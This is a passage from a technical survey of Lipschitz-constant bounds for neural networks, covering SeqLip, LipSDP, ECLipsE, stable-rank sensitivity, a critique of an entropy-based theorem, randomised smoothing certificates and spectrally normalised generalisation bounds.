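Rescaling can also tighten the product bound. In the tiny network, dividing the incoming weights of the two units by 5 and 10 turns the rows of the first matrix into perpendicular vectors of length one, so its spectral norm is 1. The outgoing weights become 5 and 10, with norm √125 ≈ 11.2. The product bound falls from 14.1 to 11.2, which is the true constant.

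With an activation function such as tanh, rescaling would change the function the network computes. But the bound computed from the rescaled matrices still applies to the original network, because the scaling factors cancel in its Jacobian.

### SeqLip: measuring the alignment

SeqLip, from Scaman and Virmaux, takes account of how neighbouring layers line up. It works as follows:

1. In the formula for the Jacobian, replace each ReLU layer by a diagonal matrix D with entries between 0 and 1. Allow every such D, whether or not some input produces it.
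2. Write each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, and split the Σ of each inner layer into two equal factors √Σ, one for the ReLU layer on either side.
3. The Jacobian is now a product with one factor per ReLU layer, of the form √Σ_{k+1} V_{k+1}ᵀ D U_k √Σ_k. (At the two ends of the network, the full Σ takes the place of √Σ.)
4. Find the largest norm that each factor can have over all choices of D, and multiply these norms.

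The gain depends on how much larger each layer's top singular value is than its second. Scaman and Virmaux proved that when it is far larger, each ReLU layer multiplies the product bound by about the best alignment that D can create between the top output direction before it and the top input direction after it. The best D switches off the units where the two directions have opposite signs. For random directions in many dimensions, the best alignment approaches 1/π. With five weight matrices and four ReLU layers, SeqLip would then improve on the product bound by a factor of π⁴, or about 97. For two spiked layers with random top directions, Scaman and Virmaux's theorem lowers the bound from 49 to about 27. The guaranteed improvement vanishes as the second singular value approaches the first.

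ReLUs can therefore restore part of the alignment that the matrices lack. Two perpendicular directions can have an alignment of up to 1/2 when the right units are off. So the pair of spiked layers with a norm of 5.02 can have a Lipschitz constant of at least 24.5 with ReLUs between them.

Scaman and Virmaux tested SeqLip on networks with 20 units per layer, trained to fit a function of two variables. Because the networks had only two inputs, searching a grid of points for the largest Jacobian norm gave a value close to the true Lipschitz constant.

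| Layers | Product of Frobenius norms | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 648 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 4,283 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 |
| 7 | 22,341 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 7,343,800 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product bound is about 5 times the grid-search value with four layers and over 1,100 times with ten. SeqLip reduces these factors to 3.3 and 144. The product of Frobenius norms is looser than the product bound, because each layer multiplies the bound by an extra factor equal to the square root of its stable rank.

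On a trained AlexNet, the product bound was 36.2 million and SeqLip gave 5.45 million. The SeqLip figure is an estimate, because it used only the 200 largest singular values of each layer and a greedy search over D. The greedy search came within 1% of the maximum wherever Scaman and Virmaux could check it, but it can miss the maximum, so its result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

### LipSDP: using the slope of the ReLU

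The product bound uses only the fact that a ReLU does not increase distances. A function that flips the sign of its input has this property too. A ReLU, however, never decreases when its input increases. If the number entering a unit changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δa between 0 and Δz, so

Δa · (Δz − Δa) ≥ 0.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, built a method called LipSDP on this inequality. In its version with one multiplier per unit, LipSDP-Neuron, the steps for a ReLU network are these:

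1. Multiply the inequality for each unit i by a number λᵢ ≥ 0 and add them all up. The sum is non-negative for every change that can occur in the network.
2. Look for L and multipliers λᵢ such that L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² is at least twice this sum, where Δx and Δy are the changes in the network's input and output. Require this for all values of Δx and the Δa's, including combinations that the network cannot produce.
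3. If the requirement holds, L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² is never negative for real changes, so L is a valid bound.
4. Both sides are quadratic, so the requirement amounts to a certain matrix having no negative eigenvalues. Finding the smallest L under such a condition is a semidefinite program, which standard software solves in polynomial time.

For the tiny network, multipliers of 5 and 1.25 prove L² = 125, which is exact. LipSDP-Neuron also gives the same answer however one rescales the ReLU units. LipSDP-Layer, a version that needs less computation, uses one multiplier per layer, and its answer can change when the units are rescaled.

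Fazlyab and colleagues proposed an even tighter version, with extra constraints that link pairs of units, but it turned out to be wrong. In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) tried it on a small network that approximates a cosine and has a true Lipschitz constant of about 1. The method accepted arbitrarily small values of L as upper bounds on it.

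LipSDP's running time rises quickly with network size. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 units and over 12 minutes with 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues handled deep networks by cutting them into pieces of a few layers and multiplying the pieces' bounds, which brings back the product bound's slack at every cut. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) instead splits the large matrix condition into smaller ones that are together equivalent to it, so no accuracy is lost.

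Kuang and colleagues cite reports that the product bound is too large by factors from 10² to over 10²⁰. The upper figure comes from an experiment by Fazlyab and colleagues on a 100-layer network with random, untrained weights. A factor of 1.6 per layer is enough to reach 10²⁰ at that depth, so the figure is weak evidence of how loose the bound is for trained networks with a few layers.

### ECLipsE: one layer at a time

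Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, split LipSDP's condition exactly into one condition per layer and then choose the multipliers layer by layer. Their method carries forward a matrix M_k that measures changes after layer k, in such a way that ΔaᵀM_kΔa never exceeds ‖Δx‖². For a ReLU network:

1. Start with M_0 = I, the identity.
2. At each hidden layer, choose a diagonal matrix Λ of multipliers and set M_k = Λ − ¼ΛW_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀΛ. A small semidefinite program picks Λ so that the next weight matrix amplifies the measured changes as little as possible.
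3. At the output, L² is the largest eigenvalue of W_K M_{K−1}⁻¹ W_Kᵀ.

M_k describes an ellipsoid that contains every change after layer k that an input change of length one can cause. The ellipsoid is long in some directions and short in others, so it shows the directions in which the output can change most. The product bound in effect replaces the ellipsoid with a ball at every layer and loses this information.

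Choosing the multipliers one layer at a time can give a looser bound than LipSDP, which optimises them all together. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a single multiplier per layer, given by the explicit formula λ = 2/σ1(W_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ), so it doesn't need to solve a semidefinite program. On the tiny network, ECLipsE gives the exact value, 11.2, and ECLipsE-Fast gives 12.5. Xu and Sivaranjani report that their methods ran up to several thousand times faster than existing ones on deep networks and gave similar bounds.

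Kuang and colleagues compared ECLipsE with simple rescaling on a classifier of handwritten MNIST digits. The network had three weight matrices, two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units and an accuracy of at least 97%. Its product bound was 26.78. Searching for the best rescaling of the units lowered the bound to 21.94 in 31 seconds, and ECLipsE lowered it to 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. At equal margins, the certified radius is 22% longer with rescaling and 50% longer with ECLipsE than with the product bound.

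Rescaling thus achieved just over half of ECLipsE's reduction in about a ninth of the time. More than half of the removable slack in this network's bound therefore came from how its weights were scaled, not from the function it computes. Kuang and colleagues add that the two methods differ little in some other cases, such as when the network is trained with an adaptive optimiser.

### Cheaper and local bounds

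A method called loop transformation, which *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) places between the product bound and LipSDP, needs only matrix norms. It separates each activation into a linear part and a remainder. For a ReLU, one such split is ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, and for two weight matrices it gives

L ≤ ½ · σ1(W_2W_1) + ½ · σ1(W_2) · σ1(W_1).

The first term uses the norm of the multiplied matrices, so misalignment between layers makes it smaller. The bound is 12.7 for the tiny network. It is 27.0 for the two spiked layers with perpendicular top directions and ReLUs between them. For those layers, the product of the layer norms is 49, and the true constant can be 24.5 or more.

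Scale remains the main obstacle for the tighter methods. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP and the methods derived from it as still much less scalable than the product of norms. Kuang and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler that removes some of the remaining slack by adding an exponential-time search around the semidefinite program.

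*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) tightens the bound by restricting the network's inputs to a ball around one point. At each layer, the method computes each unit's input at the centre of the ball and bounds how much it can change within the ball. If the unit's input stays positive, the ReLU's slope is 1, and if it stays negative, the slope is 0. Only units whose input range includes zero keep the full range of slopes from 0 to 1. The method then applies the ECLipsE recursion with these narrower slope ranges before moving to the next layer, so the amount of computation grows linearly with depth.

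A local bound can remove slack that no method based on weights alone can remove, because the offsets help determine which units are active. In the example with 100 units, all are active near x = 3, so their slopes cancel and the local constant is 0. In Xu and Sivaranjani's experiments, the bounds approached the norm of the Jacobian as the ball shrank. However, a certificate based on a local bound holds only for input changes that stay inside the ball. In a larger ball, more units can switch on or off, which loosens the bound.

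## Theorems about typical sensitivity, and what entropy adds

The bounds in the previous section all concern the most damaging change to an input. Random noise is easier to analyse, because a short calculation gives its average effect.

As the Background section showed, the root-mean-square stretch of random noise by a matrix with d inputs is the Frobenius norm divided by √d. To first order, a small change δ to a network's input x changes the output by Jδ, where J is the Jacobian at x. So for noise with no preferred direction and a mean squared length of ε²,

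mean squared output change ≈ ε² · ‖J‖F² / d,

where ‖J‖F is the Frobenius norm of J. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, derive the same result, but their ε is the variance of each entry, so they have no division by d. They call the Frobenius norm a measure of average-case sensitivity and distinguish it from the highly specific perturbations of adversarial attacks.

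For a ReLU network, the formula is exact as long as the noise does not switch any unit on or off. In the tiny network from the Background section, both units are inactive at x = (0.2, −1.4), so the Jacobian is zero and the formula predicts no change. This is correct for noise shorter than 1, but longer noise can activate a unit. The Jacobian also depends on x. Novak and colleagues measured sensitivity along elliptical paths through the input space of a network trained on MNIST digits, and found that the network was much less sensitive near training images than away from them.

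The ratio of worst-case to typical sensitivity is √(d / stable rank) for a Jacobian, just as for a single layer. The spiked layer, with one singular value of 7 and 99 of 0.718, has a ratio of 7. The Jacobian of a whole classifier with C classes has at most C non-zero singular values, whatever its weights, so its stable rank is at most C and the ratio is at least √(d/C). This lower bound is 17.5 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images with 3,072 input values and ten classes. It is 12.3 for ImageNet, a larger photo collection with 1,000 classes, at the usual 150,528 values per image.

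A concentrated spectrum can also make a layer less sensitive to noise relative to its signal. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) defines the noise sensitivity of a matrix M at an input x as the mean squared change in the output Mx, divided by ‖Mx‖². For Gaussian noise with variance ‖x‖² in every entry, the paper proves that this sensitivity equals ‖M‖F²‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖², which is at least the stable rank of M. Such noise is √d times as long as x, where d is the number of entries in x. If the noise is scaled to the same length as x, the minimum sensitivity is the stable rank divided by d.

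For the spiked layer this minimum is 0.02. Inputs along v1 reach it because they come out seven times longer, while noise keeps its length on average. In the flat layer, whose singular values all equal 1, signal and noise both keep their length, so the ratio is 1. Arora and colleagues saw a similar effect in a trained image classifier when they injected Gaussian noise with 10% of the length of a layer's input. The noise's relative size fell rapidly in the layers above. However, an attacker who perturbs the input along v1 gets the same sevenfold amplification as the signal.

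### How far noise must go to change the class

Which of two classes scores higher depends only on the difference between their logits. The Jacobian of that difference has one row, so its stable rank is 1 and the ratio of worst-case to typical sensitivity is √d, whatever the spectra of the weight matrices. Random noise therefore has to be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to flip a linear two-class decision.

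Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, drew this distinction for linear and quadratic classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to nonlinear classifiers and to an attacker who picks the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. With m = 1 this is noise in a random direction, and with m = d it is an ordinary adversarial attack.

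For linear classifiers, they prove that, with high probability, the shortest class-changing perturbation in the subspace is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one overall. The proof uses the fact that a fixed unit vector projected onto a random subspace has an average squared length of m/d. The estimate is accurate for m of a few hundred and rougher for m = 1. So an attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does.

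For nonlinear classifiers, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues requires the boundary between two classes to be nearly flat. They measure flatness by finding, at each boundary point, the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and taking the smallest of these radii. This radius must be at least 5d/m times the distance from the input to the boundary, a factor of more than 750,000 for ImageNet images when m = 1. They could not measure the curvature in full, but in two-dimensional slices of one classifier's boundary, their estimate met the condition when m was about a thousandth of d.

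The √(d/m) estimate nevertheless worked well on four trained image classifiers. When m was 1% of d, perturbations restricted to the subspace had to be 10.4 to 11.0 times as long on average as unrestricted ones, close to the predicted factor of 10. This was the smallest subspace tested, so the measurements do not cover a single random direction. Fawzi and colleagues also built a perturbation from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at varying positions and sizes. Its subspace had one dimension for every 228 in the image, yet the perturbation was imperceptible and changed the predicted class. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including correlated Gaussian noise.

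### A proposed bound based on entropy

The Frobenius norm already determines the average effect of small noise. *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning*, by Ronald Katende, nevertheless proposes spectral entropy as a way to capture typical sensitivity where operator-norm bounds capture only the worst case. Its central result on this point is Theorem 5.1. In the notation above, with H for the spectral entropy of the Jacobian (from unsquared singular values), the theorem is

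mean squared output change ≤ K · ε² · exp(H),

where K depends only on the number of outputs.

This inequality cannot be true, because entropy ignores scale. For the function f(x) = cx, where c is a constant, all d singular values of the Jacobian equal |c|. Their entropy is log d for every non-zero c, so the right side is always Kε²d. The left side is c²ε², which is larger than the right side when c² > Kd.

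The proof starts correctly. Katende derives the mean squared change ε²‖J‖F²/d and rewrites the squared Frobenius norm as

‖J‖F² = (σ1 + σ2 + ...)² · Σpᵢ²,

where pᵢ is each singular value's share of their sum. Two things then go wrong. The squared nuclear norm, (σ1 + σ2 + ...)², disappears into the constant K, although it depends on the weights. And the proof appeals to standard inequalities between Σpᵢ² and exp(−H), but the one that holds without an extra factor is Σpᵢ² ≥ exp(−H). It gives a lower bound:

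mean squared output change ≥ ε² · (σ1 + σ2 + ...)² · exp(−H) / d.

Restoring the nuclear norm would make the theorem trivially true. Since Σpᵢ² is at most 1 and exp(H) is at least 1, the bound already holds without the entropy factor, which would only loosen it.

A correct upper bound has to bring in a norm. The following repair is a new derivation and not part of Katende's paper. The squared Frobenius norm equals σ1² times the stable rank, and the stable rank is at most the effective rank exp(H), by the chain of inequalities proved earlier. Therefore, to first order,

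mean squared output change ≤ ε² · σ1² · exp(H) / d.

The bound is exact when only one singular value is non-zero, and also when all d are equal. Between these extremes it can be loose. The spiked layer has a typical sensitivity of 1 and a worst case of 7. Its effective rank is 88.7, so the repaired bound on typical sensitivity is 7 × √0.887, or 6.6, barely below the spectral norm. The lower bound is 0.83, much closer to the true value. Replacing the effective rank with the nuclear-to-spectral ratio, 11.2, would tighten the upper bound to 2.3.

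The repaired bound also has little practical use, because the Frobenius norm gives the typical sensitivity itself and takes less computation than the entropy.

### Concentration at a fixed norm

Whether concentrating a layer's spectrum helps or hurts stability depends on what stays fixed. The table compares the flat layer with layers whose spectra have the same shape as the spiked layer's, each rescaled to match the flat layer in one norm. All the layers have 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and the flat layer's typical and worst-case sensitivities are both 1.

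| Held fixed | Typical sensitivity, flat → spiked | Worst case, flat → spiked |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm, at 1 | 1 → 0.14 (falls) | 1 → 1 (unchanged) |
| Frobenius norm, at 10 | 1 → 1 (unchanged) | 1 → 7 (rises) |
| Nuclear norm, at 100 | 1 → 1.28 (rises) | 1 → 8.96 (rises) |

The first two rows follow from the stable rank for any pair of matrices of the same size. Typical sensitivity is σ1 · √(stable rank / d), so at a fixed σ1 it falls as the stable rank falls. Worst-case sensitivity is the Frobenius norm divided by √(stable rank), so at a fixed Frobenius norm it rises as the stable rank falls. In the third row, moving some of the total from a smaller singular value to a larger one always raises the Frobenius norm, and also raises σ1 if the larger value is the top one.

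Katende's paper favours low entropy in some places and high entropy in others. After Theorem 5.1, Katende states that concentrated spectra give smaller typical sensitivity, and later recommends penalising entropy during training to improve stability. Elsewhere, the paper associates low entropy with instability. One corollary concerns the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how training responds to changes in the labels. When the sum of its eigenvalues is fixed, lower entropy allows a larger worst-case response. Another result links higher entropy to a smaller gap between the largest and the median singular value of the Jacobian, and a passage on random initialisation associates falling entropy with chaotic, unstable networks.

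Most of this conflict disappears once we state which quantity is fixed. The remark about typical sensitivity makes sense in the table's first row, where σ1 is fixed. The corollary and the result about the median both fix a sum of eigenvalues or singular values, so they belong in the third row.

A training penalty on entropy does not hold any of these norms fixed. An optimiser could reduce the entropy of the flat layer by raising one singular value from 1 to 7 and leaving the other 99 unchanged. The effective rank would fall from 100 to 93, but worst-case sensitivity would become seven times as large and typical sensitivity would rise by 22%.

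Even when two matrices have the same spectral norm, entropy can order them incorrectly by typical sensitivity. For example, one matrix might have one singular value of 1 and 99 of 0.1, while another has ten of 1 and 90 of zero. The effective rank is about 88 for the first and 10 for the second, so by entropy the second is far more concentrated. But the second has a typical sensitivity of 0.32, compared with 0.14 for the first. Their stable ranks, 1.99 for the first and 10 for the second, give the correct order.

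### Katende's experiments

The paper's experiments mostly concern attributions, which map how strongly each input pixel influences the score of the predicted class. Here the attribution is the gradient of that score with respect to the input. For each input, Katende measured how much the attribution changed under small random perturbations and compared this change with the spectral entropy. The correlations were weak on MNIST and CIFAR images, and on MNIST they also varied between training runs.

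One would expect a weak correlation, because attribution instability is a change in the Jacobian between nearby inputs, and the spectrum at a single input does not determine how quickly the Jacobian changes. For example, the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero, however small the change in input.

Katende also compared models trained with and without a mild spectral penalty. The attribution distance in the table measures how far the distribution of attributions moves when the inputs change slightly.

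| Dataset and model | Spectral entropy | Largest / median singular value | Attribution distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no penalty | 3.101 | 1.183 | 220.4 |
| CIFAR-10, with penalty | 3.102 | 1.124 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-100, no penalty | 3.900 | 1.270 | 47.5 |
| CIFAR-100, with penalty | 3.901 | 1.260 | 14.1 |

The attribution distance fell by 77% on CIFAR-10 and by 70% on CIFAR-100, while the entropy changed by 0.001. The penalty may well have steadied the attributions, but this did not show up in the entropy. Katende attributes the improvement mainly to suppressing extreme singular directions rather than reshaping the whole spectrum. In another check on CIFAR-10, the unstable model had the higher entropy but the lower ratio of largest to median singular value, and the two models differed little in measured instability.

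It is also unclear which matrices these entropies describe. The Jacobian of a ten-class network has at most ten singular values, so its entropy cannot exceed log 10, or 2.30 in natural logarithms. The reported CIFAR-10 value of 3.10 is above that limit. Base-2 logarithms would raise the limit to 3.32, and the paper describes the entropy in its plots as "layer-averaged", which may mean that it includes other matrices too. In any case, steadier attributions do not show that the predicted class is harder to change. Experiments that alter a network's spectrum and then attack its predictions, covered in a later section, are better evidence on that.

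### Why an average is not a certificate

A bound on the mean squared change gives a guarantee about random noise. Suppose the flat layer directly produces a classifier's logits, with a margin of 2. The class cannot change unless the logits move by at least √2. For noise with a root-mean-square length of 0.5, the mean squared movement is 0.25, so by Markov's inequality at most 0.25/2 = 12.5% of noise samples can change the class. The same calculation gives 12.5% for the spiked layer, but the certified radius is 1.41 for the flat layer and only 0.20 for the spiked one. The certified radius matters against an attacker, who can choose the few perturbations that change the class instead of sampling at random.

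For a single matrix, the typical sensitivity implies a worst-case bound, because σ1 is at most the Frobenius norm, which is √d times the typical sensitivity. This bound is 10 for both layers. It is usable for the spiked layer, where σ1 is 7, but very loose for the flat one, where σ1 is 1.

Even that fails in a nonlinear network, because the Jacobian at one input does not limit the Jacobian elsewhere. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) analyses an exactly solvable case with two equally common classes whose inputs follow spherical Gaussian distributions with equal variance. The best possible classifier assigns one class the probability 1/(1 + e^(−αr)), where r is the signed distance from the decision boundary and α measures how well separated the classes are. The sensitivity of this probability is α/4 at the boundary and falls off quickly on both sides.

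With α = 4, the sensitivity is 1 at the boundary but only 0.0013 at a distance of 2. From there, an input change of 2 brings the probability down to one half, but linear extrapolation from the local slope predicts that a change of about 370 is needed. The logit behind this probability has a slope of 4 everywhere if the training loss is cross-entropy. Training on squared error gives the same boundary but a logit that is steepest there. With three or more classes, Panahi and colleagues prove that the sensitivity of the probabilities can have a local minimum at the boundary. A small local sensitivity is therefore not evidence that the boundary is far away.

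### Randomised smoothing: a certificate from noise

Noise can yield a certificate if one changes the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. For an input x, g predicts the class that f returns most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every entry corrupts x. If that class has probability p > 1/2, then g predicts the same class for every input within a distance of

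s · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a bell curve. With s = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58.

Their proof considers the base classifier that would be most favourable to an attacker:

1. Moving the input by δ moves the centre of the noise by δ. The attacker wants f to return the original class less than half the time around the new centre.
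2. All that one knows about f is that it returns this class with probability at least p around the old centre. Many classifiers fit that description.
3. Among them, the one that loses the most when the centre moves has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This follows from an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistics, which identifies the best test for telling two distributions apart.
4. For that classifier, the probability around the new centre is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/s). It stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than s · Φ⁻¹(p).

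No larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone, because the classifier in step 3 exists. For a linear two-class base classifier, smoothing does not change the classifier, and the radius equals the true distance to the boundary. Suppose that distance is 0.1 for an input with 10,000 entries. Noise with s = 0.05 has a typical length of 5, fifty times the distance to the boundary, but it crosses the boundary only 2.3% of the time. So p is 0.977, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and the radius is 0.1.

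The formula contains no singular values of the weight matrices. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the "black-box" property, since the certificate depends only on class probabilities and works for any classifier without modification. The radius is still a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, however. Cohen and colleagues point to a later result that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed class probability changes by at most 1/s times the change in the input, so averaging over noise produces a function with a known Lipschitz constant no matter how sharply f varies.

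The certificate applies only to g, so f is as vulnerable as before. It also relies on sampling, because nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence limit for p, accepting a 0.1% chance that a certificate would be wrong. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Even when f assigns all 100,000 copies to the top class, the confidence limit stays slightly below 1, which caps the radius at about 3.8 times s.

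They trained the base classifiers on noisy images, since a network trained only on clean images tends to fail under this much noise. The following ImageNet results use the best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

| Radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Noise level s |
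|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. At s = 0.25, the noise on an image of 150,528 values has a typical length of 97, nearly 200 times the radius of 0.5.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which instead bases its certificates on bounded Lipschitz constants, argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses. Lowering the rate takes more samples, and smoothing already runs the network thousands to tens of thousands of times per image.

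Smoothing can also certify a prediction when no class has a majority, using the full formula (s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) for the two most likely classes A and B. With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.20, the radius is 0.36s. However, a valid confidence statement must then cover every class that might be the runner-up, which makes it less precise when there are 1,000 such classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) reduces this loss of precision by grouping the unlikely classes together.

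Attacks on smoothed classifiers usually need perturbations larger than the certified radius. Delattre and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the base classifier's own smoothness, which the standard formula leaves out. The worst-case classifier in step 3 of the proof switches abruptly at its boundary, and a network whose class probabilities have a small Lipschitz constant cannot do that. Including this constant in the formula gives a larger certified radius, but the result depends on a valid bound on the constant, which is hard to compute for a large network.

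*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) derives a certified radius for a classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of both its weights and its input. The radius depends partly on the layers' spectral norms, so training penalises similarity between the directions of a layer's weight vectors (the rows of W) to keep these norms small. The penalty takes little compute during training with noise, because when a layer's inputs are Gaussian with equal variance, the correlations between its outputs before the ReLU equal the cosines between its weight vectors. Making the weight vectors perpendicular without changing their lengths preserves the Frobenius norm and moves the layer from the spiked case towards the flat case in the second row of the table of fixed norms. This reduces the worst-case sensitivity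 and leaves the typical sensitivity unchanged.

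## Generalisation bounds in which stable rank appears

Stable rank also appears in generalisation bounds, theorems that limit how much worse a classifier does on new data than on its training data. One computes such a bound from the weights and the training set, without any test examples. The bounds in this section have the form

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + complexity term.

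The first term counts the training examples that the network gets wrong or gets right by a margin of less than γ. The second usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The inequality holds with high probability if training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information, and theorists call it vacuous.

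### Two bounds from 2017

In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) proved a bound whose complexity term grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms divided by the margin γ. The term also includes a correction factor that depends on the ratio of each layer's (2,1) norm to its spectral norm. The (2,1) norm is the sum of the lengths of the rows of W, each of which is one unit's weight vector.

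Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 images and found that the product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margins removed this growth. They also trained the network on random labels, which it can only memorise, and its margins were then much smaller relative to the complexity term.

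Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, gave a simpler proof of a similar bound. For K weight matrices of width at most h and inputs of length at most B, its complexity term is, up to a constant and a small extra term,

√( B² K² h ln(Kh) · [σ1(W_1)² ⋯ σ1(W_K)²] · [sr(W_1) + ... + sr(W_K)] / (γ² N) ),

where sr is the stable rank. The main factors are the square of the product bound and the sum of the stable ranks. A layer's (2,1) norm is at most √h times its Frobenius norm, with equality when all units have weight vectors of the same length. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore note that the final version of Bartlett's bound is the better of the two.

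### Why the stable rank enters

The proof uses the PAC-Bayes method, which bounds the average error of a network whose weights carry random noise. If the noise hardly changes the outputs, the bound carries over to the original network. The argument runs as follows:

1. Rescale whole layers so that they all have the same spectral norm β. In a ReLU network without offsets, this does not change the function.
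2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every weight. In each layer, the noise forms a matrix whose spectral norm is, with good probability, at most about s√(2h ln(4Kh)).
3. The output then changes by at most a constant times Bβ^K times the sum of the ratios between each noise matrix's spectral norm and β. To keep every logit within γ/4 of its old value, s can be at most proportional to γ / (K B β^(K−1) √(h ln(Kh))).
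4. The complexity term grows with the distance between the trained weights and a reference point fixed before training, measured in units of the noise. With zero as the reference point, the relevant quantity is the sum of the squared Frobenius norms divided by 2s².
5. Substituting the largest allowed s gives β^(2K) times the sum of ‖W_k‖F²/β². The first factor is the product of the squared spectral norms, and the second is the sum of the stable ranks.

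The Frobenius norm thus measures how far the weights are from zero, and the spectral norm limits how much noise they tolerate.

At fixed spectral norms, concentration lowers the bound. When rescaled to a spectral norm of 1, spiked layers (one singular value of 7 and 99 of 0.718) give a complexity term one seventh as large as flat layers (100 equal singular values) do, because their stable rank is 2.04 instead of 100. At fixed Frobenius norms, concentration raises the bound for networks with more than one layer. Replacing flat layers with spiked ones in a K-layer network multiplies the complexity term by 7^(K−1), because the term depends on the product of the layers' spectral norms but only on the sum of their stable ranks.

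Rescaling a single unit also changes the bound, although the network's outputs stay the same. In the earlier example of two 100 × 100 identity matrices, rescaling one unit by a factor of 100 halves the sum of stable ranks but raises the squared product of spectral norms from 1 to 10,000. The complexity term therefore becomes about 70 times as large.

Neyshabur and colleagues compared their bound with one based on counting parameters. Theirs can be tighter only if the stable ranks are well below h/K, even when B times the product of spectral norms is no larger than γ. For ten layers of width 1,000, that means well below 100. A random square matrix of that width has a stable rank of about h/4, or 250, so the bound can improve on parameter counting only if training has concentrated the spectrum.

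### Compressing a trained network

Arora and colleagues derived the same bound by compressing the network. If a network can be replaced by one with q parameters and nearly the same outputs on the training set, the smaller network's complexity term is roughly √(q/N). They removed every singular value below a fraction δ of the largest, which leaves a matrix of rank at most sr/δ². For the spiked layer with δ = 0.2, only one singular value remains, so the layer can be stored as 200 numbers instead of 10,000. The flat layer keeps all its singular values for any δ below 1.

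The weakness of this argument is that it assumes the worst about the resulting error. Later layers might amplify it by their full spectral norms, so δ has to be tiny when the product bound is large. Arora and colleagues avoided this with a compression method whose errors behave like random noise:

1. Before training, fix a set of random matrices with entries of 1 and −1.
2. After training, record one number for each random matrix, the sum of its entries multiplied by the matching entries of W.
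3. Rebuild an approximate W by multiplying each random matrix by its number and averaging the results.

Only the recorded numbers count as parameters. The number a layer needs depends on its cushion, the largest μ such that ‖Wx‖ ≥ μ‖W‖F‖x‖ for every training example, where x is the layer's input. A large cushion means that the layer stretches real signals much more than noise. A low stable rank allows a large cushion but does not guarantee one. In the spiked layer, μ is 0.7 if all inputs lie along v1 and 0.07 if they are all perpendicular to it. The flat layer has a cushion of 0.1 whatever its inputs.

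The number of parameters also depends on a similar cushion for the Jacobian of the layers above. The bound contains no product of norms, but it holds only if the network behaves almost linearly under the compression noise.

Arora and colleagues measured these quantities in VGG-19, a convolutional network that reached 92.45% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training greatly increased the cushions, especially from layer 8 upwards. In layers 9, 12, 15 and 18, the effective number of parameters was between 1% and 3% of the actual number. It was 95% of the actual number in layer 1, about four times the actual number in layer 4, and about six times in layer 6.

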